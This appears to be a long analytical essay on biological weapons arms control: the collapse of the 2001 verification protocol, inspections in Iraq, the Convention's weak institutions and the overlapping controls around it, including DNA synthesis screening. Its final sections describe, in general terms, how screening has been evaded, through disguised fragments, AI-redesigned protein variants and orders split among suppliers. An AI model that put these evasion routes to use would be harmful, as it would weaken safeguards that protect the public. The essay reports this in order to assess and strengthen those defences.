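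Chemical plants were easier to inspect than biological ones. Mahley noted that the chemicals used to make nerve gas and similar weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies produce them at a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. An international body could list these plants and visit them regularly. Finding an unlisted plant would be suspicious in itself, much more so than finding an unlisted fermenter, because so many ordinary businesses have fermenters.

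The companies seem to have been happy with the result. *The CWC and the BWC* (2000), an earlier issue of *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, reports that inspectors had carried out more than 900 inspections by December 2000, nearly a third of them at industrial sites. The president of the main American chemical trade association said that the inspected companies had given only favourable reports of the inspections.

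In the same issue, Tom Inch, who chaired the committee advising Britain's national authority for the chemical treaty, was less satisfied. Inspectors had not yet chemically analysed a sample on any routine visit, because what they saw and heard had broadly satisfied them. The inspectorate also kept so much information confidential that his committee could not judge how well the system was working. The companies' approval therefore shows that they could tolerate inspections, but it is weaker evidence of whether inspections would expose a determined cheat.

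The *Bulletin*'s editors regretted that discussions between governments and biotechnology companies had often been superficial and sometimes polarised. Companies had little reason to trust an inspection system that nobody had tested on them, and governments found it difficult to test one without the companies' help.

### What inspectors achieved in Iraq

While diplomats in Geneva discussed whether biological inspections could work, UN inspectors were carrying them out in Iraq. After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. On paper, UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview anyone, copy documents, take samples and fly surveillance aircraft over the country.

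Iraq at first admitted only to some defensive research. In 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraqi officials said made animal feed. The inspectors had doubts, but what they saw there did not prove that the officials were lying.

UN inspectors eventually uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme largely by tracing its purchases. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, but hospitals use very little of it, and by early 1995 inspectors had calculated that about 17 tonnes were missing. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents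 into bombs and missile warheads. CSIS lists anthrax, botulinum toxin, aflatoxin and ricin among the agents Iraq acknowledged making. UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, supervised the demolition of the Al Hakam production plant in 1996.

This history is strong evidence that biological inspections can work. Before the defection, inspectors forced Iraq to admit to producing biological agents, mostly through the kind of detective work that the CSIS experts later recommended. But this took them four years, while a team investigating a facility under the 2001 draft would have had three and a half days. The inspectors also needed powers that no government had offered to accept voluntarily. Iraq accepted them after a military defeat and while under severe economic sanctions.

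Even with these powers, UNSCOM couldn't establish that the programme was over. Inspectors can more easily show that a country has made anthrax than that it has none left. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but could not produce adequate records to prove this. Many governments continued to suspect that Iraq had kept some, until American searchers found no stocks after the 2003 invasion.

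The inspections also exposed Iraqi secrets unrelated to banned weapons. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Governments fear this kind of disclosure, according to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Iraq had already ended its cooperation in 1998, and UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff that December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country.

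### Three explanations for the failure

Some people attribute the protocol's failure to technical impossibility, others to industrial secrecy and others to political choice. These explanations overlap, but they imply different things about whether a better negotiation could have succeeded.

The argument that verification is technically impossible is that no one has found a way to inspect every laboratory that could make a weapon, or to discern the intentions of the people who work there. If verification means near-certainty, it probably is impossible. However, the Iraqi case shows that inspectors can sometimes uncover a large programme, and Clinton's officials had been willing to accept a protocol that fell short of verification. More than 50 governments supported the draft despite knowing about the technical problems. These problems explain why the protocol would have been weak, but not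 why some governments preferred to have no protocol.

Industrial secrecy explains many of the draft's details, including the exemption for medicine plants and the host's control over access, but it is less convincing as the cause of the collapse. PhRMA accepted declarations and investigations, so negotiators could have tried to satisfy it by dropping random visits. But Mahley said that no modification would make the protocol achieve its objectives. Companies may have had their main influence earlier, when their opposition helped prevent the cooperation and trials that might have produced a stronger text.

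The remaining explanation is political choice, and not only by Americans. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted exact definitions of terms such as "biological weapon". A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it didn't know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set quantities of germs below which a laboratory would count as innocent. Ward thought these limits would protect secret programmes, since a few kilograms could be enough for an attack. Russia also tried to bar evidence from defectors such as Pasechnik and Alibek.

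Among developing countries, Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to let an international panel overrule a government that refused to export biological equipment. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan said that wide differences remained, and asked to go back to the old bracketed draft.

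Ward had an interest in showing that his own government was not to blame. Pearson's account suggests otherwise. On the first two days of the July session, over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries urged the group to use Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision, though they did not promise to accept it as it stood. According to the Acronym Institute, some diplomats suspected that others had rushed to praise the text because they expected the Americans to reject it. The Americans announced their rejection before any of these governments had to decide whether to sign, so we can't know how many were sincere.

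The collapse in 2001 is best explained by political choice, because the United States rejected a text that its allies were ready to accept. Technical problems and companies' fears had made that choice easy by weakening the draft so much that American officials could say, with some justification, that they were giving up very little. Ward may also be right that Russia or Iran would have blocked the text later.

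Pearson urged the other countries to take the text to the UN General Assembly and bring it into force without the United States. None of them did. When the session ended on 17 August, the Ad Hoc Group could not agree on a report of its proceedings.

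## The Convention's institutions since 2001

At the Convention's review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed formally closing the Ad Hoc Group, which had held the inspection talks, and members suspended the conference until November 2002. They then settled for yearly meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous germs. They have worked in much the same way since, with a review conference about every five years and smaller meetings in between.

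### An office of four people

The Convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when its members created the Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva within the UN's disarmament department. The unit began with three people, and the 2022 review conference added a fourth post. It organises meetings, collects members' yearly reports and helps governments join the treaty and write the laws it requires. The unit has no authority to carry out inspections or judge whether a member is complying.

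The table sets the unit beside the two inspectorates. The staff figures are Patrick and Barton's for 2024, and the budgets are approximate.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | about 2,500 | more than €400 million |
| OPCW | about 500 | about €80 million |
| Implementation Support Unit | 4 | about $1.4 million in 2020, including the Convention's meetings |

The philosopher Toby Ord, who gave the $1.4 million figure in *The Precipice* (2020), pointed out that an average McDonald's restaurant has a larger budget. The Convention's budget has probably grown since then, because members have added a post and many more days of meetings. Comparing it with the IAEA's whole budget also slightly exaggerates the gap, since the IAEA spends much of its money on promoting nuclear medicine, power and safety. But the IAEA's inspection work alone costs well over €100 million a year.

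In February 2026 members provisionally agreed to expand the unit but left the number of new staff blank, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). More staff would let the unit help more governments, but would not make it an inspectorate unless members also gave it the power to ask questions and demand answers.

### Yearly reports that nobody checks

Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, and expanded them in 1991. In these reports, a government describes its high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. The reports are meant to reduce suspicion by showing other members what a laboratory is for.

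Many governments don't take part. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for SIPRI, give the support unit's figures for the 189 members between 2020 and mid-2025:

- 60 members reported every year.
- 76 reported in some years but not others.
- 53 did not report at all, and 35 of these have never reported since the exchange began in 1987.

Smith and colleagues blame the gaps in the record mostly on administration. The official who compiles the report has to gather facts from the ministries of health, agriculture, science and defence, but controls none of them. If that official changes jobs, the next one may have to start again. This explanation is plausible and fairly encouraging, because training and better software could fix the gaps.

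The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists every government that has reported, but the public can read a report only if that government consents, and usually only a minority do. Other members can read all the reports, though generally only in their original language.

Nobody checks the reports because members have never authorised anyone to do so. They agreed to exchange information, but checking it would be verification, which they have failed to agree on. A government can use its own intelligence to look for errors and raise them privately. But the Soviet Union filed reports from 1987 that left out the weapons programme it was running. Russia acknowledged the earlier work in its report for 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted it.

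Without inspectors to test the declarations, even a complete set of reports would mainly show which governments have well-organised civil servants.

### How one government can stop a decision

Members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no government formally objects. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks, often describes consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. The consensus requirement comes from past practice, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), but members treat it as binding and apply it to procedure as well as substance.

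A government that dislikes a proposal can therefore object to the agenda instead of arguing against the proposal. In 2023 the members' annual meeting failed to adopt its rules of procedure, partly because of a dispute over observers' rights, and discussed nothing of substance. The 2024 meeting achieved no more. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts how Russia blocked the agenda in December 2025 and the meeting ended after one of its three planned days.

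Other arms control talks have similar trouble. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition kept a UN conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Some delegations defend consensus as the foundation of cooperation between states. They have a point, because the Convention cannot force an outvoted government to carry out a decision. A country that had voted against inspections could keep the inspectors out. The argument is much weaker for decisions that require nothing of the objecting state, such as setting up a panel of scientists.

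### The Working Group

The most serious attempt to strengthen the Convention since 2001 began in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The review conference set up a Working Group, open to all members, and gave it seven subjects:

- cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology, under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
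- national laws and their enforcement
- help for countries that suffer a biological attack, under Article VII
- the Convention's organisation and finances

The conference also decided in principle to create two permanent bodies, which the negotiators call mechanisms, and left the Working Group to design them. One would review new science. The current draft gives it a large Review Group of experts, a Reporting Committee of up to 25, and temporary groups for particular topics. According to The Brussels Times, Guterres noted in December 2026 that the Convention has no permanent body for this work, so members still rely mainly on a brief review every five years.

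The other mechanism would help poorer countries with laboratories, training and disease control, and voluntary contributions would largely fund it. Many developing countries care about this help at least as much as about science advice, and negotiators have tried to give the two mechanisms matching clauses so that neither side feels cheated.

Agreement seemed close in December 2024. The chair proposed that members hold a special conference in 2025 to create both mechanisms without waiting for the rest of the package. On the second-to-last evening, Russia blocked the proposal, saying it understood the group's mandate differently. UNODA's official account says only that one member objected. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) describes Meyer's speech the next day as the most furious its reporter had seen in international diplomacy. Thirty-nine governments, including the United States,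 signed a paper disputing Russia's interpretation, but the paper had no practical effect.

That month, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) described the talks as a chance to unite countries around a "pragmatic, non-discriminatory and future-oriented agenda" and stressed the wide interest in cooperation under Article X. Russia had also used the Working Group to repeat its accusations about Ukrainian laboratories, in papers that SIPRI dates to August and December 2023. Meyer told Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, that such mutual accusations between Russia and the United States made dialogue harder than it had been in the Cold War (*Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial*, 2026).

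The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 and scheduled three more weeks of meetings in 2026. In its drafts, green marks text that governments have accepted in a formal session, and yellow marks text they have accepted only in informal talks. Meyer estimated that green and yellow text together made up roughly 60% of the draft on the first day of the February session. The support unit calculated that the share was 93.5% after the August session.

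These percentages make the talks look more advanced than they are. Governments accept even the green text only provisionally, and can withdraw their acceptance if the whole report fails. The remaining few per cent also contain the oldest disputes. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally, and Meyer ended the meeting early so that delegates could consider whether they were serious. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the talks went better for the rest of the week, mostly in small closed groups, but that some countries had only one delegate and could not follow them all.

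Exports are perhaps the hardest subject. Some countries want a way to challenge governments that refuse to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says the issue remained deeply contested after August. Iran, India, Pakistan and China had raised the same complaint in the talks on the 2001 draft protocol.

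Members also disagree about whether the yearly meeting should be able to make decisions between review conferences. If it can't, members might have to wait up to five years to fix a problem with one of the new mechanisms.

Russia and Iran have raised the most general objections, but the United States has also often objected alone. In August it opposed letting the cooperation fund accept money from non-members such as the European Union, while every other delegation that spoke wanted more donors. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a proposal on the yearly reports, and Meyer remarked on their agreement.

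The draft contains no verification system. It would have the 2027 review conference set up another working group, open to all members, to develop possible measures. Governments agree on creating this group, but in February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the bans in Articles I and II, while others wanted it to also cover the promise of cooperation in Article X. They also disagree about whether every measure must be legally binding. Supporters of this requirement argue that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others reply that voluntary measures could add to a binding core.

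The tenth and final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on their report "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Meyer warned in August that unless that conference can put the decisions into effect immediately, some might have to wait for the next one in 2032.

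Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work elsewhere. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is one possibility, because it bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X to argue over.

### The American proposal for AI verification

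On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol and resisted legally binding verification ever since. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

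The administration did not explain how the system would work. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and The Trench found no fact sheet or background paper accompanying it. The United States submitted no paper on the system to the Working Group's December session. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, spot outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When someone asked how anyone would establish that an AI verification system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

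Fluegel, writing shortly before that event, thought diplomats were paying too much attention to the technical details. He saw the speech mainly as a political opening and suggested offering the administration something it would like, such as a chance to supply American AI tools to poorer members. There is little sign that this has worked, as American negotiators were still questioning references to legally binding verification in August 2026.

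Smith and colleagues examine what AI could contribute. In principle, it could search scientific papers, satellite images and the yearly reports for patterns worth investigating. The IAEA is exploring similar methods to help its analysts. But much of the biological data is incomplete and easy to misread, and a weapons laboratory's publications and purchases may look much like those of a vaccine laboratory.

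Some arithmetic shows why this is a problem even for a good system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and ten of them are secretly working on weapons. An AI system correctly flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones:

- Guilty laboratories flagged: 9
- Innocent laboratories flagged: 5% of 9,990 ≈ 500
- Share of flagged laboratories that are guilty: 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

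Such a list would help inspectors, because visiting 509 sites is much easier than visiting 10,000, but the Convention has no inspectorate. Smith and colleagues add that it has no agreed procedure for judging or contesting what an AI system finds, so the system's findings could deepen disputes. Russia and the United States would each be unlikely to accept an accusation based on the other's AI model.

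They see more promise in routine work. An AI tool could extract facts from scattered government files, draft the yearly report for an official to check, and flag contradictions with the previous year's report. They know of no government that yet uses AI this way for the Convention. Such a tool would help with the administrative gaps they think explain most missing reports, but it would not stop a government from deliberately filing a false one.

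### Whether the first form locks in

The Convention's history since 2001 seems to support the idea that an international institution gets stuck in the form it first takes. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a general argument for this in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). People adapt to an arrangement and build other plans around it, which makes it harder to change. The founders of political institutions also often deliberately make the rules difficult to change.

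Both processes are visible in the Convention. It has no organisation to settle what Article X requires, so each member interprets the article for itself, as *BWC Article X* (2025) observes. Governments have now defended their different interpretations for decades. The lack of permanent experts also makes it harder to appoint any. Diplomats change posts every few years, and by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those present had taken part in the earlier effort to teach delegates how science advice works.

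A simpler explanation is that governments still disagree about the things they disagreed about in 2001. If so, the Convention would look stuck even if its original form had no influence. A change in the United States' position helps separate the two explanations. The United States stopped the protocol in 2001, but in 2024 it supported a much smaller reform, along with most of the governments that had wanted the protocol. This time a different government, Russia, stopped the reform, which suggests that the consensus rule is a major reason reforms fail.

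The chemical weapons treaty allows members to vote when they can't reach consensus. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The vote led to investigations, which Russia has refused to recognise. If the Convention's members had been able to vote in December 2024, they would probably have both mechanisms by now.

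The IAEA's history is also evidence against the strongest form of lock-in. The agency started with weak inspections and gained much stronger ones after Iraq deceived it. But it already had inspectors, who could explain what they had missed and propose remedies. The Convention's members learned of a far larger deception at about the same time, and they had no comparable staff to work on a response.

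The Convention has changed too, but only through small additions: yearly reports, a support unit and a Working Group that put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. Consensus therefore allows growth, as long as each step is too small for any member to think it worth blocking. If no member blocks the Working Group's report, the 2027 conference will ask a new group to look for ways to verify the ban, 36 years after the 1991 conference asked VEREX to study the same problem.

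## The web of prevention: overlapping controls in place of inspection

Governments, companies and scientists put other obstacles in the way of biological weapons while the Convention's members argued about inspections. These include criminal laws, export controls, laboratory rules, disease surveillance and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. People in the field call them the web of prevention. No central body runs it, and parts of it exist mainly for other reasons, such as stopping epidemics.

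### From deterrence to prevention

Graham Pearson, who later defended the 2001 draft protocol, proposed a "web of deterrence" in 1993, while he ran the laboratory at Porton Down. He argued that no arms control treaty was certain to work completely, so governments should back it up with export controls, protection against disease, and a firm response to any country that acquired or used the weapons. In the *Introduction* to their book *A Web of Prevention*, Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) trace his phrase to NATO, where it described a mixture of conventional and nuclear forces. Pearson's list began with global, verifiable arms control, and he wanted the other measures to support inspections, not replace them.

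By the late 1990s Pearson was thinking more about regional wars and terrorists. He changed the name to "web of reassurance" and added controls on who could handle dangerous germs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the idea in September 2002, a year after the inspection talks collapsed. According to its *Report on "Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity"* (2003), the ICRC asked governments to pass strict laws and prosecute anyone who broke them. It asked scientists and companies to adopt codes of conduct, submit risky research to independent review, and supervise people with access to sensitive technology. The ICRC called the combination a "web of prevention" and said each measure was necessary but none was sufficient. Probert's *ICRC targets biological weapons* reports that one ICRC official said the measures would have been necessary "with or without an inspection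 regime".

Feakes and colleagues think diplomats in the 1990s focused almost entirely on a single treaty, and that few officials had an overview of all the measures against biological weapons. They argue that no treaty could solve the problem permanently and that governments could not manage it alone. This view became more popular after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, because they drew attention to small groups that a treaty between states was unlikely to stop.

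Some people opposed more controls. When the astronomer Martin Rees called in 2006 for scientists to forgo dangerous experiments, the security engineer Ross Anderson replied that natural diseases kill far more people than weapons do. If Western universities refused to teach pathology to Sudanese students, he wrote, Sudan would be worse at stopping the next epidemic. This is a good argument against restricting education, but a weaker one against checking DNA orders, which is only a small inconvenience to honest customers.

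### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known account of why such an arrangement might work. She studied polycentric governance, in which many partly independent authorities make rules instead of a single one. Her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers thought so many overlapping local governments must be chaotic. In her later research on policing, she never found a large department that served its neighbourhoods better than smaller departments served similar neighbourhoods nearby.

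Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied this research to climate change. She thought that cities, companies and families should not wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions. She also described what helps a polycentric system succeed:

- Each body has real freedom to make rules in its own area.
- Action brings local benefits as well as global ones.
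- Participants learn from one another's experiments.
- They can monitor one another, and trust that most others are complying.
- Larger bodies can deal with those who refuse to contribute.

The biological case clearly meets the conditions about freedom and local benefits. A laboratory that prevents leaks protects its own staff, and a country that spots outbreaks early protects its own people. There is also some learning, since regulators and companies have borrowed from one another's rules on DNA orders. Monitoring is much weaker, because governments cannot see into one another's defence laboratories and nobody checks the yearly reports they exchange under the Convention. The Security Council could in theory deal with those who refuse to contribute, but its permanent members can veto action against themselves.

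Partial participation also does less to prevent biological weapons than to cut emissions. A city that burns less fuel helps the climate a little even if its neighbours do nothing. But if nine DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, a tenth can still fill it. Ostrom accepted that no arrangement can eliminate opportunism, and this matters more when a single cheat could start an epidemic.

### Criminal law and Resolution 1540

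Most governments have laws against making or possessing biological weapons, and these are the only part of the web under which anyone can be imprisoned. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every state, including those outside the Convention. According to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021), states must enforce controls on how people produce, use, store and transport biological materials, so that terrorists cannot divert them. A Council committee collects governments' reports on what they have done and helps match requests for assistance with offers.

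Criminal law lets the police act before an attack. Patrick and Barton cite a jihadist plot in Cologne that German authorities foiled in 2018, after the plotters had made ricin. Foreign intelligence agencies had noticed online purchases of castor beans, the source of the toxin.

The resolution is weakened because each government carries it out for itself. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, points out that it also sets no rules for laboratories. A group could therefore look for the country with the weakest enforcement. The resolution targets people acting without a state's authority, so it does little about a government's own weapons scientists.

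### The Australia Group

The Australia Group began in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies through ordinary trade. The group's members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each requires its exporters to get a licence before selling them abroad. The lists cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and equipment such as large fermenters. If one member refuses a licence, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a similar sale, so that the buyer can't just buy from another member.

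The Australia Group had 43 members in 2021, according to Novossiolova and colleagues. India joined in 2018, but China and Russia are not members. Membership is voluntary, and the group cannot penalise anyone. Giordano writes that much of what a weapons programme needs can now move as data, such as genetic sequences and laboratory protocols, or as a service from a contract laboratory in another country. Governments can require licences for these transfers too, but there is no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect.

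Export controls also produce records. Sellers' records of Iraq's huge purchases of growth medium gave UN inspectors their best evidence in 1995. These records were of limited use until inspectors could ask Iraqi officials where the material had gone, so inspection deserves part of the credit.

### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

The web does include one kind of international investigation. Any UN member, even one outside the Convention, can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack. The Secretary-General can then send a fact-finding team, which reports to all UN members. The Security Council does not have to approve the investigation, so a permanent member cannot veto it. Britain's 1969 draft of the Convention included a similar provision, but the superpowers removed it.

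The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks has no permanent inspectors. It relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate, and its teams need access to the site. Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, but negotiations over access kept the team out until August. The team then confirmed that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used near Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say by whom. No Secretary-General has used the mechanism for an alleged biological attack, which would be harder to investigate because the outbreak might be natural.

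The mechanism's largest gap is that it applies only to the use of biological weapons. A government could stockpile anthrax without giving the Secretary-General any authority to inspect the stockpile.

### Disease surveillance

Doctors and public health laboratories are probably the most likely to notice a biological attack. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also use unofficial sources, such as press reports, and ask the government to confirm them. Governments revised the regulations in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS.

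The WHO cannot punish a government that hides an outbreak, and governments have a reason to hide one, because other countries may stop trade and travel with them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which deprived the organisation of money and expertise. Poor countries often lack the laboratories to identify an unusual disease.

Surveillance can also detect an outbreak without revealing its cause. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated ten salad bars with salmonella and sickened 751 people. Health officials found the outbreak quickly but blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the truth emerged a year later, when the cult's leader accused some of his followers. Investigators have much better genetic tools now, but scientists still disagree about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from.

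### Laboratory rules

Biosafety means preventing accidents, while biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse. A locked door can serve both purposes. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, the highest of which is for germs such as Ebola. The WHO publishes guidance, but national regulators and funding agencies decide what is compulsory. Bakanidze, Imnadze and Perkins (2010) show in *Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* that the health regulations, the Convention and Resolution 1540 overlap in what they require of laboratories, so a government can meet several obligations with one set of rules.

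American laboratories report hundreds of accidents each year, some only after a delay. Patrick and Barton describe a student who pricked her finger with a needle in 2016 while working on the chikungunya virus and told nobody until she fell ill and doctors diagnosed the infection. Inspections are occasional, and according to Smith and colleagues they still involve comparing inventories, door records and equipment logs largely by hand. They also offer little protection against a trusted employee. If the FBI was right, the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who already had permission to work with the bacteria.

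In July 2026 the White House issued a policy restricting dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make germs more transmissible or deadly. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on what the research could lead to. This should cover more new organisms, but it requires officials to predict the results of experiments.

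### From Asilomar to mirror life

Scientists sometimes restrain themselves before governments act. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk. The US government turned their advice into conditions for federal funding in 1976. The scientists complied partly because the pause was short and they helped write the rules. But they had left weapons off the agenda, and the conference did nothing to stop the Soviet programme from using these techniques.

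The recent debate is about mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one version of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape immune systems and natural predators, and so spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had worked towards making mirror cells.

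Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Other researchers question how well one could survive in nature, or worry that restrictions would spread to individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting medicines. The proposal would restrict whole organisms but not molecules, so most of that research could continue. Mirror bacteria are relatively easy to renounce, as germ weapons were in 1969, because few people think they are giving up anything they need. But self-restraint works only on those who agree to it, and the warning might give ideas to somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

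### How suppliers check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. This is convenient for researchers, but it could let someone make a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. Companies therefore screen orders, usually as follows:

1. Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. American guidelines from 2024 told suppliers to do this for every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.
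2. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines it. Many matches are innocent, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends similar checks on anyone who will receive the material later.
4. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

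*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when the Stony Brook researchers made poliovirus from its published sequence. Private developers had written screening software by the middle of that decade. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both orders and customers. People often credit the members with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that estimate is old and rough. Membership is voluntary, and a company that doesn't join avoids the cost of screening.

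### Tests of the screening

Outsiders have repeatedly found gaps in this system. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address in London. In a test they made public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They used simple methods to disguise the fragments, and 36 of the suppliers sent them. None of the fragments was dangerous alone, and turning them into a virus would take considerable skill. But the test was strong evidence that voluntary screening, as companies then practised it, would often fail against someone trying to evade it.

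Researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tested the software itself, in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into tens of thousands of variants with unfamiliar sequences, then ran these through four screening programs, some of which missed many of them. After the developers made improvements, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. The speed of the improvement is encouraging, but the result doesn't apply to suppliers that don't use the software.

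By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants suppliers' policies to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily identify the weak ones.

Even a system that good would be much more effective if suppliers reported refusals to the police instead of only turning buyers away. If 80% of suppliers screen, and those that do catch a dangerous order nine times in ten, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of refusal (0.8 × 0.9). If the buyer can then try others without consequences, and each has the same independent chance of refusing, the probability that at least one of five fills the order is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. If suppliers report every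 refusal, however, the buyer has a 72% chance of being reported on the first attempt.

### From voluntary checks to law

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 American guidelines on DNA screening, and the new policy arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

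The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. New benchtop machines must not run a job unless an approved screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

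Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it easier to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to start. Three experts told *Science* about other weaknesses, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Esvelt said that a determined attacker could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not apply to machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work.

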